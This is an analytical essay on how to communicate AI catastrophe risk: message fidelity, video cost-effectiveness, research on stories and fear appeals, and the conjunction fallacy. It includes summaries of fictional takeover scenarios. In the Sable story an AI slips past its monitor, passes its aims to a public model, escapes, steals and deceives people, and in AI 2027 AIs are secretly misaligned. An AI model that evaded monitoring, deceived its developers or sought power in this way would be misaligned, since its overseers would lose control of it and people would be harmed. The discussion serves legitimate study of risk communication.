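If each person with the right idea counts as one unit of good and each person with a wrong one does *h* units of harm, the video is worth 50,000 − 200,000*h* and the talk is worth 6,000 − 500*h*. The video is better if 44,000 is greater than 199,500*h*, so *h* must be below about 0.22. That makes the video better than the talk if it takes five people with the wrong idea to cancel out one person with the right idea, but worse if it takes four. Once *h* passes 0.25, the video does more harm than good.

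The comparison assumes that the video and the talk cost the same. If the money for one video could pay for five talks to different audiences, the limit falls to about 0.10. With nine talks, the talks win even if wrong ideas are harmless, because they give the right idea to 54,000 people. But a better script that halved the share of viewers who got the wrong idea would raise the original limit to 0.44. The talk's 60% may also be due more to its audience than to the format, since people who sit through a long talk are usually interested already. A million randomly chosen people might learn much less from it.

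The result then depends on how harmful the wrong ideas are, which Vaughan later said his article had neglected. In a discussion about a new organization promoting effective giving, the practice of choosing charities by their results, he wrote that any idea can be misunderstood as it spreads but some misunderstandings do more harm than others. He considered effective giving fairly safe to spread because it was close to ideas people already had and he knew of no earlier attempt that had caused much trouble. He was happy for people to promote it widely, in effect treating *h* as small.

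For AI, the size of *h* depends on the mistake. A viewer who imagines robots with red eyes but wants AI companies to be careful has the details wrong, but this does little harm. A viewer who decides that the warnings are a sales pitch may be harder to reach later, if weak versions of an argument do make people resist better ones. The same short video could easily produce both reactions.

### Choosing the words that survive

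Raymond Arnold, a member of the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, thinks large groups lose nearly all the detail anyway. In *You Get About Five Words* (2019), he asks how much nuance people can share if they want to act together. Someone who talks to a colleague at 100 words a minute for three hours every workday says 4.3 million words in a year and can clear up confusion as it arises. The amount of nuance people can share falls quickly as the group grows.

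| People to coordinate | What they can be expected to share |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Millions of words of conversation |
| 10 | A few books, or perhaps 200,000 words |
| 100 | Several blog posts |
| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Many thousands | About five words |

Arnold warns that he made up the numbers, and only the first row of his table rests on a real calculation. He wants readers to take the idea "seriously but not literally". One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version, *You have about Five Words*, thought that at least a thousand effective altruists had read a book's worth of the same material. A group that selects for people who like reading can evidently share more than Arnold's table allows, but the public is not selected that way.

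His claim is about coordination rather than individual understanding. Thousands of people can each read a long book about AI, but if they read different books or remember different chapters, they can't rely on one another to know any particular argument, only a slogan they have all heard. So Arnold's limit matters more to a campaign for a treaty than to someone explaining misalignment to a friend.

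One commenter on *You Get About Five Words* decides in advance which five or so words he wants readers to remember, and tries to write longer pieces that those words can stand in for when necessary. His examples include "Outside, social distance, wear mask" for Covid and "Default AI destroys all value" for AI. The Covid slogan works well because someone who knew nothing else would still roughly follow the full advice. The AI slogan doesn't include any action to take, and someone who hears it could reasonably conclude either that research should speed up or that it should stop.

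"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has six words and does better in this respect, because it clearly implies that nobody should build it, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. The incrementalists have a harder job, because it is hard to see which five words would lead a stranger to support all their measures at once. If Arnold is even roughly right, large audiences will tend to hear the demands that are easy to shorten, whether or not they are the best ones. Careful wording can reduce this problem, but a conditional policy will still take more words to state than a ban.

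### The case for a simpler pitch

Some people think most explanations of AI risk could drop much of their detail without losing anything the public needs. *KISS AI Safety*, named after the engineering motto "Keep It Simple, Stupid", offers a four-sentence pitch: Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people. Nobody understands how these machines work. The evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate. If that stays true, people will lose control of their future or all die.

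Much of the post argues against jargon such as "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the point that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Following that advice loses very little here, since a listener who hears the point in plain words doesn't need the term.

The four sentences also leave out steps in the argument, which is riskier. Machines that lie and cheat can kill everyone only if they become far more capable than they are now and people fail to stop them. Informed people disagree about whether either will happen, so the last sentence is too strong by the test for distortion. But it includes "if that stays true," a condition missing from the book's title, so listeners can understand that developers might still fix the problem. Changing "will" to "could" would bring the pitch closer to what most people in the field believe without adding words.

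The post's only evidence that the pitch works is that its author has tried it, including on people without technical backgrounds. The author also claims that AI risk is easier to explain than climate change, and challenges readers to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. A commenter did so clearly, comparing the warming Earth to a sink that fills because its drain is partly blocked. This suggests that a good explainer can describe most subjects briefly, though it doesn't refute the post's advice.

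Linch Zhang (2026) reached a similar view after reviewing earlier introductions to AI risk. He thought they tended to use too much jargon and overcomplicate things with extraneous details and arguments against imagined opponents. They also often included digressions on how they differed from other accounts, such as Yudkowsky's, though newcomers have no reason to care about those differences. He tried to avoid these problems in an essay presenting the simplest case for AI catastrophe, but he acknowledges that some jargon remained and that he kept some unnecessary details because he couldn't make the essay entertaining without them.

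Zhang believes that an ideal introduction would answer objections so subtly that readers never noticed. He managed this for a few common objections but wasn't skilled enough to do it for all of them. The approach makes sense as craft, since a rebuttal to an objection a beginner had never thought of may confuse them. But readers who don't notice the objections may also not realize that experts dispute the conclusion, and the experiments on easy texts suggest that they would be less inclined to consult an expert. A writer could avoid most of this problem by saying in one sentence that knowledgeable people disagree and leaving the details for later.

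The two advocates of simplicity disagree about using science fiction. *KISS AI Safety* supports comparisons with *The Terminator* because everyone already knows the story of people losing control of powerful machines. A speaker can then correct the details by explaining that a superintelligence would be more likely to release a virus than to build metal skeletons. Zhang faults earlier introductions for sounding like science fiction and says that in 2026 introductions no longer need to. Neither offers a test of these claims. The comparison may help listeners who have no picture of the danger, but it may also give critics such as Paris Marx, who already calls the danger a science-fiction storyline, another reason to dismiss it.

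### If the careful people stay silent

Vaughan's model seems to imply that organizations with complicated ideas should avoid social media. Some effective altruists accept the model but reject this conclusion. They point out that people will discuss a movement online whether or not its members take part. If its members stay silent, strangers will learn about it from critics, from enthusiasts who half understand it, and from people borrowing its arguments for their own purposes. A brief account will lose some nuance, but probably less if the writer knows the subject.

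If half of the 200,000 viewers who got the wrong idea would have picked up an equally wrong one elsewhere, the video is responsible for only 100,000 mistakes, and it does better than the talk as long as *h* is below about 0.44 instead of 0.22. This adjustment is larger for a subject that is already widely discussed, as AI now is, than for one that would otherwise remain obscure, as earning to give fairly much was before its promoters took it to the newspapers.

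Joining in also has drawbacks. Social media companies show users more of whatever gets a reaction, so the most provocative version of an idea may spread furthest no matter who posts the careful one. Researchers can also lose hours correcting people who misread them on purpose. It might be better to leave most of this work to people whose job is explaining research, as MIRI has done by building a communications team. But a hired explainer is one more person in Vaughan's telephone game, and needs to understand the subject well.

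### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure how much useful attention AI safety videos get for their money. Chen works at Manifund, which had funded several such projects and was thinking of supporting more, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × alignment weight

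They divide the total by the channel's cost, including the value of unpaid time and subtracting advertising revenue. When creators didn't supply their own viewing figures, Abramovitch generally assumed people watched a third of each video.

| Weight | What it measures | How they set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | How influential or useful the average viewer is | 1 for a random person anywhere in the world; usually 1 to 10 |
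| Fidelity | How important the message is and how well the video conveys it | 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos; usually 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread | From −1 to 1 |

Abramovitch found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy about 8 viewer-minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 if someone paid people the world's average wage to watch. A Super Bowl advertisement would also provide about 8, or 24 after giving extra weight to its American audience. The comparison is somewhat unfair because two of these figures have no quality adjustment. But Mox, which used this kind of estimate to justify a paid fellowship for twenty video makers, quoted about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar without mentioning quality, still more than ten times the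 8 that advertising buys.

In Abramovitch's ranking, the best results came from two channels that earn money, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of about 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Chen said they were more confident in the relative rankings than in what one quality-adjusted minute was worth, but comments on the estimate show that the rankings were fragile too.

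Some of the problems were with the data. Miles wrote that the estimate put his funding at about three times the actual amount and left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computing channel. By his account, this understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen replied that the $1 million cost was meant to include the income Miles had given up, so part of the disagreement is about how to count unpaid work. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said that the figure for his clips should have been 389 minutes per dollar, not 18. After accepting Abramovitch's higher estimate of his costs, he lowered his figure to 160, before any adjustment for quality.

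Better data would not have settled how Trazzi's clips should rank, because he and Abramovitch disagreed about how to weight their quality. Abramovitch gave them an overall quality weight of 0.1, partly because he thought clips of other people's podcasts were a poor way to get a message across. Trazzi calculated a weight of about 1, arguing that much of his viewing time came from clips of two to four minutes and that his audience was older and richer than people assume. At 160 minutes per dollar, the clips score 16 with Abramovitch's weight, about a tenth of a good channel's score, and 160 with Trazzi's, which is within the range for a good channel. Trazzi had an obvious interest in the higher score, and he halved his own fidelity weight after another commenter objected to it, but Abramovitch's weight was also a personal judgement.

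Abramovitch asked roughly fifty people which AI safety video makers they watched, and based Miles's high audience weight, 12, partly on their answers. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch had met most of them at Mox or at a weekly social event in San Francisco. He said he particularly wanted to reach people who could do technical work, and asking this group is a reasonable way to find out who inspires future AI researchers, but a poor way to find out who persuades voters. A funder who wanted public support for a treaty could use the same formula, give ordinary viewers more weight, and get a quite different ranking.

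Measuring attention in minutes also favours longer videos. Michael Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters much less than the first, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips got 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' channel, 7 for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute video. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than a hundred million watch for two minutes. Another commenter preferred reaching the hundred million to reaching four million.

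Nobody in this exchange could say how much difference the viewing made. One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. The closest anyone came to a result was a video from Siliconversations, a channel missing from the ranking, that urged viewers to email their political representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every forty views. According to Trazzi, that was many more than the same campaign got from a collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations. He thought the video succeeded because all of it was about sending emails. This supports Arnold's advice to decide what people should take away, but the emails don't show that the senders understood the risk.

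The estimate also leaves out the danger that worried Vaughan. The fidelity weight can be very small but not negative, so a video that leaves most viewers with a wrong idea counts as a weak success rather than harmful. The alignment weight can be negative, but it measures the message the creator sends, not the one viewers receive. Leaving out this harm is like setting *h* to zero in the example of the video and the talk, where the video would then win by 50,000 to 6,000. To allow for harm, an evaluator would have to ask viewers what they thought the video had said, then decide how bad each mistake was.

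## What stories add and what they cost

Counting viewer-minutes can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Many people who explain AI risk believe that stories change more minds than arguments do, and psychologists have run enough experiments to test part of that belief. A story here means an account of particular characters and of events that cause one another over time. *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) defines stories roughly this way and includes case studies and eyewitness accounts as well as novels and films.

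### How a story persuades

A story presents one case and leaves the audience to infer the general claim about the world that an argument would usually start from. Someone who follows a story about an AI deceiving its makers may conclude that AIs deceive people, and the storyteller never has to defend that claim because the events seem to demonstrate it. Since each event causes the next, the ending can also feel inevitable, even if the plot could have gone many other ways.

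Absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation, also takes up attention and feeling that people would otherwise use to think of objections. Dahlstrom cites experiments in which people read narrative texts twice as fast as explanatory ones and remembered twice as much, whether or not they already knew the topic. Stories influence people even when they know the events are fictional. One of the few things that weakens this influence is noticing that the author wants to persuade them. This is a problem for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because readers can tell from the title what Yudkowsky and Soares want them to believe.

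Memorable stories can mislead, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples. A column carried by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, describes evidence that people recall stories more easily than statistics, which can bias their beliefs even when accurate figures are available. Television has a similar effect. Crime is far more common in TV dramas than in American life, and heavy viewers think the world is more dangerous than it is. When a news report contains both overall figures and individual cases, readers tend to base their impressions on the cases. So if a writer attaches a probability to a frightening story, as in the earlier power-grid example, readers may remember the story and forget the probability.

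These mechanisms work whether or not the story is true. Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018), in *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, call storytelling "agnostic to truth" and point out that scientists have no special talent for it. People who dismiss AI risk can tell stories too. Their story that rich men invented an apocalypse to sell software has villains and a motive, and people can follow it without studying machine learning. Dahlstrom thinks that experts who refuse on principle to tell stories leave a persuasive tool to their opponents. But he also warns that once people accept a story, they tend to reinterpret evidence against it rather than doubt the story.

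### Stories compared with other messages

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined the results of experiments on whether stories shift people towards the views they contain. They reported the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, combined newer experiments on film, television and radio, but measured the effects in standard deviations, which are based on how much people normally differ from one another. The table converts the older figures to standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

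| Outcome | 2016 correlation | 2016, in standard deviations | 2025, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is worth having, since it would put the average person who saw the story ahead of about 62% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Braddock and Dillard's high 2016 figure for behaviour is less reliable than the others because it is based on only five studies, with 978 participants. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size when researchers waited before measuring them, but the effects tended to be smaller in real-world settings than in laboratories and online.

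However, both sets of figures measure stories against no message or an irrelevant one. A writer choosing between a story and an argument needs to know which works better when the content is the same. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of that kind. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Other researchers have found a modest advantage for stories, so the question is still open, but any advantage is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

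The effect of stories may also depend on the medium. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found an overall correlation of only 0.063 between narrative and persuasion. Stories in audio and video had a detectable effect, but printed ones did not. If the same holds for AI risk, stories may help a video slightly more than a book.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Their experiments can't test this, because the researchers supplied the audience. If they are right, stories are valuable mostly because they reach more people, and someone who already has a captive audience, such as a senator at a hearing, gains little by telling one.

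Anecdotes seem to have an advantage when people are emotionally engaged. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when a threat is severe, concerns health or affects the audience personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, was unrelated to health or affected other people.

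It isn't obvious which description fits AI. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be and would affect everyone in the audience. But a person who thinks of AI takeover as a film plot may not feel threatened, and might respond better to figures. Few good figures exist for an event that has never happened, though, and most of those available are estimates by experts who disagree. The choice between stories and statistics also depends on the speaker's goal. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another review of health messages, links statistics more closely to beliefs and attitudes, and stories more closely to intentions.

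### Letters from 2050

A recent experiment on climate change tested a story against a report with the same content. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a dry policy document. Others read letters that an AI had written in the voice of someone living in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, sex and location, chose a picture, and received letters in which that child described life as an adult.

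Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither detectably changed their support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, average support in each letter group was slightly lower than among parents who read the report, by no more than 0.05 points. The researchers also let everyone keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. Donations were 3 or 4 percentage points more common after the letters, which could easily be chance, though a real difference of that size is also possible. Letters from one's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

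In an analysis they had not planned, Powdthavee and colleagues found that the letters made the good future seem 0.3 to 0.4 points less likely on another seven-point scale. Parents who thought the good future unlikely also tended to support the policies less. The letters may therefore have both moved and discouraged people, although the researchers are rightly cautious about this explanation.

The main analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the initial checks. Parents who finish two letters may differ from those who finish two reports, so the comparison is less reliable than random assignment would suggest. Parents also read the letters only once, and may have found an AI's imitation of their child unconvincing. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a story's success by how strongly people say they felt.

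### Does fear backfire?

People who tell stories about AI risk usually hope to alarm their audience as well as interest it. Health campaigners have disagreed for decades about whether alarming people is wise. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Opponents argue that frightened people protect themselves by ignoring the message or finding fault with it.

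In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations further in the intended direction than milder messages or none. Fear backfired in some experiments, but the researchers couldn't identify any circumstances in which it reliably did so. In the few studies with three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no worse than the moderate ones.

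The messages worked better when they told people what to do and assured them that they could do it or that it would help, though messages without this assurance still had a positive effect. Fear also worked better when recommending one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than habits, such as regular exercise.

This advice is hard to apply to AI risk. Someone frightened by a poster about measles can get vaccinated and be safer the same week. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest protesting, voting and talking to friends, but none of this makes a frightened reader noticeably safer unless millions of others do it too. The YouTube video that asked viewers to email politicians at least gave them a single, easy task, though no one could honestly promise that it would work.

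Most of the research also concerns dangers that people face individually. One exception in the data Tannenbaum and colleagues collected is a 1965 experiment by Powell, which compared threats to listeners, their families and the nation. The threat to the family was persuasive, but the threat to the nation had almost no effect. Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it would be useful to repeat the experiment with a threat to everybody.

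Even for vaccination, researchers know more about how fear appeals affect what people say than about how they affect behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, which covers 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions but only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

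### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Stories about the future have a further problem. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, because it is another thing that has to happen, but people often feel that it makes the story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension.

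The invasion probably raised the estimates because it gave the diplomats a reason to leave. It is easier to picture diplomats leaving after tanks cross a border than going home for no reason. A good storyteller supplies such reasons at every step, so a better story may create a stronger illusion.

An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose a story about an AI takeover has eight steps, and a reader thinks each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole story is

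0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

A sceptic might stop there and conclude that the risk is 17%. But that is only the chance of a takeover that follows this plot. Suppose instead that there are ten independent ways for an AI to take over, each with only a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Any story about one of these ten routes would be 97% likely to be wrong, and a reader who dismissed it for that reason would miss most of the danger. Refuting one route completely would lower the total risk only from 26% to 24%. Similarly, chess players facing a strong computer can be almost sure of losing even though any sequence of moves they predict will almost certainly not occur.

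The 26% depends on the routes being independent, which is doubtful for AI. The total falls to 3% if all ten require the same rare accident and always happen together, and rises to 30% if no two can happen together. The 17% assumes that one failed step ends the plan, but a capable AI might try something else. If each of the eight steps had a backup that worked half the time, each step would succeed 90% of the time and the whole plan 43% of the time.

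A reader can learn very little about the total risk from one story, whether they find it gripping or ridiculous. The parts of the story that every other route to disaster would share matter more. Doubting that an AI would steal cryptocurrency has little effect on the total, because the AI could get money in some other way, but doubting that anyone will build a superintelligence makes every route seem less likely.

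### The AI named Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story with many steps. A company called DeepAI builds an AI named Sable, which thinks much better when it runs on more chips at once. DeepAI tests this by giving Sable hard math problems and all of the company's chips for 16 hours. The company has forbidden Sable to think about improving itself, and a smaller AI monitors it for such thoughts. Under pressure to solve the problems, Sable drifts into a new way of thinking that the monitor can't follow, and decides that it should improve itself and escape.

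DeepAI plans to release only a weaker version to the public. Sable uses its knowledge of the training process to pass on its new aims and instructions for what to do next to that version. The released copies find one another, steal Sable's own code, and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They recruit people who think Sable is their boyfriend, sabotage rival companies, and build factories and biological laboratories.

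Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the electricity on. So it releases a virus that feels like a light cold and, a month later, gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give it huge numbers of chips and let AIs run much of the economy. Eventually Sable learns how to make itself far more intelligent without changing its aims, and no longer needs anyone. It may kill people deliberately, or its industry may expand until the waste heat boils the oceans.

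Alexander's main objection, on Astral Codex Ten, is to the technique that sets off the story. He doesn't think anything quite like it exists, though he doesn't find it especially implausible. But it happens to turn a world in which many AIs improve gradually into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight, which is the point on which Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the incrementalists. Alexander argues that if the pair consider the technique likely, they should have spent more time defending it, and if they don't, he can't see why they included it except to tilt the story in their favour.

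Any takeover story needs some mechanism, and critics can object to whichever one the writer picks. But this mechanism removes the period in which Shlegeris expects people to catch misbehaving AIs and learn from them. It helps readers accept, without an argument, the premise that this period won't save anyone. The limit on self-improvement that Harms pointed out at least works against Yudkowsky and Soares's own case.

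Alexander also dislikes the number of twists, because each one lets a reader say "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". Tversky and Kahneman found that details can make a story feel likelier, but the detail their forecasters heard explained the outcome. A detail that seems to be there for the author's convenience could instead remind readers that someone is trying to persuade them, and bring back the objections that absorption in the story had kept away. Alexander gives no evidence from readers other than himself, so this is a plausible guess.

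Alexander traces the twists to about 2005, when Yudkowsky began arguing about AI and critics insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it control a factory. Yudkowsky learned to answer with ingenious ways an AI could escape. Companies have since connected their AIs to everything without being tricked, so Alexander thinks a story in which people hand over control for ordinary commercial reasons would now be simpler and more believable.

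### A plainer story

Alexander prefers the approach of *AI 2027*, the scenario he worked on. He says its team learned to tell stories about superintelligence that don't sound like bad science fiction, and compares the aim to *The Martian* rather than *Star Wars*. The scenario has two endings, one where companies race ahead and one where they slow down.

| | Sable | *AI 2027*, racing ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
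| How AI becomes so capable | A new technique lets one AI think much better on more chips | AIs take over more and more of the work of AI research |
| How people lose control | The AI hides its plans and smuggles its aims into a public release | Staff notice warning signs, and a committee decides to carry on |
| How AI gains power | Theft, secret copies and a plague that only AI can treat | Companies and governments put it in charge because it is useful and their rivals are doing the same |
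| How people die | Deliberate killing, or the side effects of its industry | A biological weapon |

The right-hand column is more exciting than Alexander makes it sound. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with one of the scenario's main authors, the plot also includes Chinese spies who steal an American AI, an employee who leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a sham peace deal in which both countries' AIs are secretly misaligned. Alexander has an obvious reason to favour this version, since he rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. A better reason to favour it is that the people in the story behave in familiar ways. Readers can disagree with the committee's decision without believing in a new kind of AI, and can ask what they would want a real committee to do.

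Lifland admits that the details are unlikely. He and his colleagues tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important questions, such as whether AIs become misaligned and how governments respond, but they had to fill in particulars they expected to get wrong. For example, they forced themselves to say what the AIs would want, and he recalls giving their answer a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

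He also points out a problem that few critics of such stories consider, which is that a writer who always picks the most likely event can end up with an unlikely story. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the chance of three entirely normal years is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, so a story with no surprises is probably wrong. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more surprises, but he knew that each would give critics something to mock. A writer who avoids twists to please someone like Alexander may therefore make the story less realistic, even if it sounds more believable.

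The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more certain than they were. They thought the racing ending was more likely, and in the hopeful one humanity gets uncomfortably lucky. They tried to write a version in which people slowed down long enough to be reasonably safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Two endings show that the outcome isn't settled, but they may not make the better one feel achievable. The parents who read letters from 2050 also saw a good future and a bad one, and the letters seem to have made the good one harder to believe in than a plain report did.

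### What one example can do

The strongest reason for telling a story like Sable's is that many people can't imagine how a computer program could hurt anyone. Describing one route to harm, even a very unlikely one, shows them that it is possible. Dahlstrom suggests that a story may also help people understand subjects too large or distant for ordinary experience by showing them from one person's point of view, though he knew of no experiment that had tested this. Lifland values concreteness because when a scenario names particular events, people who disagree can say which one they don't believe and continue the argument from there.

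Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable is only an example and that nobody can know how events would go. That disclaimer is honest, but it may not protect readers much, because people use fiction to answer questions about the real world even when they know it is fiction. A writer could do more by being accurate about the details readers might take as fact. Dahlstrom gives the example of a story about making ethanol, in which a fussy yeast character won't eat lunch until the temperature is right. Readers are unlikely to believe that yeast has moods, and the temperature does matter in reality. By that standard, the names and boyfriends in Sable's story are harmless inventions. The technique that makes Sable dangerous overnight matters more, because readers may take it as information about how AI improves.

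Dahlstrom also distinguishes a story that could happen from one that is typical. A worst case may be accurate in every detail and still give a false idea of what usually happens. A writer can therefore use a single realistic story to argue that extinction is possible, but not to show that it is nearly certain.

Another part of the book handles this better. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a company has trained to keep users chatting, and describe several things it might want once it became superintelligent. In the simplest version, it cages people and forces them to chat with delight. In others, it prefers artificial companions, meaningless strings of text, or partners who are angry with it, and has no use for humans. Seeing several versions in a row makes it clear that Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting the kind of outcome rather than the details, so a reader is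 unlikely to take any one version literally. All the versions assume that training fails to give the AI the goals its developers wanted, so they can't show how likely that failure is.

### The fan fiction

The most striking claim for the power of stories in this dispute concerns *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length retelling of Harry Potter. Yudkowsky wrote it when he was almost the only person working full-time on AI risk, about fifteen years before Alexander's review. Alexander and many others thought it a strange use of his time, but Alexander now says they were completely wrong. He reports that hundreds of thousands of people read it, and that he still meets young students at MIT who publicly credit an academic adviser with their interest in AI safety but privately admit that it came from the fan fiction. He jokes on Astral Codex Ten that the book brought Yudkowsky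 a few billion dollars' worth of free labour.

This is a memorable anecdote, and it deserves the same caution as any other. If the students remember their motives correctly, it shows that a story can lead some people to change careers. It can't show how many did, because Alexander mostly meets people who already care about AI, not readers who got bored or decided that Yudkowsky's followers were odd. Some of the students might also have entered the field without reading the story. Campaigners can't learn from the anecdote how to persuade voters, because people who finish a very long book about a scientifically minded wizard aren't typical voters.

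But the experiments on stories couldn't have detected an effect like this one either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400,000 people read the book and 200 of them, or one in 2,000, became AI researchers because of it. That would have been an enormous success for a field that began with almost nobody in it, but a trial with 1,654 participants would probably have found no recruits and barely any change in the average reader's attitudes.

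## Whether to state doubts or speak with confidence

A writer who has chosen between a story and an argument still has to decide how much doubt to admit. Climate scientists faced this choice decades before most AI safety researchers did. In 1989, the climatologist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that he and his colleagues were in a "double ethical bind". As scientists, they had promised to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they wanted to prevent a disaster, which required public support and plenty of media coverage. He said this meant they had to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify and dramatise, and say little about their doubts. Schneider thought no formula could solve the problem and each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

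His critics usually stopped quoting before that last sentence, which qualified the rest, much as news stories about health often dropped the separate sentence explaining what a study could show. In 1996, Schneider complained in the American Physical Society's newspaper that one critic, Julian Simon, had also misquoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon later told the editor that the quotation was wrong. Schneider said he had been objecting to soundbites, which leave no time for caveats, and had never recommended exaggeration.

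Schneider's remedies were to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could look them up. He also urged scientists to separate what could happen, and how likely it was, from what people should do about it, which he considered a choice about values. When they gave a probability, he wanted them to explain how much it rested on evidence and how much on their own judgement.

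Yudkowsky and Soares already make their case at several lengths, in a six-word title, a short book and a long online supplement. The longer versions help readers who keep going but not people who see only the unconditional title, so the first thing people hear has to include at least some of the doubt.

### Soares's argument for courage

Soares thinks that honesty and effectiveness mostly go together when talking about AI. People often tell him he is trying to evade a trade-off between the two, which is roughly Schneider's bind. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote in 2025 while promoting the book, he urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy.

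Soares argues that listeners are good at noticing how a speaker feels, so someone who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites them to treat the belief as shameful. He thinks a speaker who describes the danger as serious and widely recognised is more likely to be taken seriously. He points out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers have all said there is a real problem, so nobody needs to present it as a fringe concern.

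He also thinks watered-down messages sound evasive. If people really believed that everyone was going to die, he asks, why would they propose a law about annual reports? Listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he added that talking about milder worries uses up time with busy officials. It may also exhaust their patience, so they stop listening when the same advocate returns a year later to say that humanity is on track to die.

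Soares's favourite example is a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that might start within three years.

The guests had clearly misjudged their listener. But the official already held the alarming belief, so the story can't show that blunt speech persuades people who don't hold it. One critic in the discussion similarly argued that the anecdote is evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them.

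### Being plain without overstating

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem. He distinguishes this from rudeness and accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. A courageous speaker can tell a senator that it's fine to disagree, offer to explain the reasoning another time, and suggest working together on something else until then.

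In the discussion, he approves of saying "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky" and then adding the opinion that humanity shouldn't be doing it. He also approves of "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He even praises the candour of an imagined AI developer who says that every AI company should ideally shut down, but that he is racing anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person.

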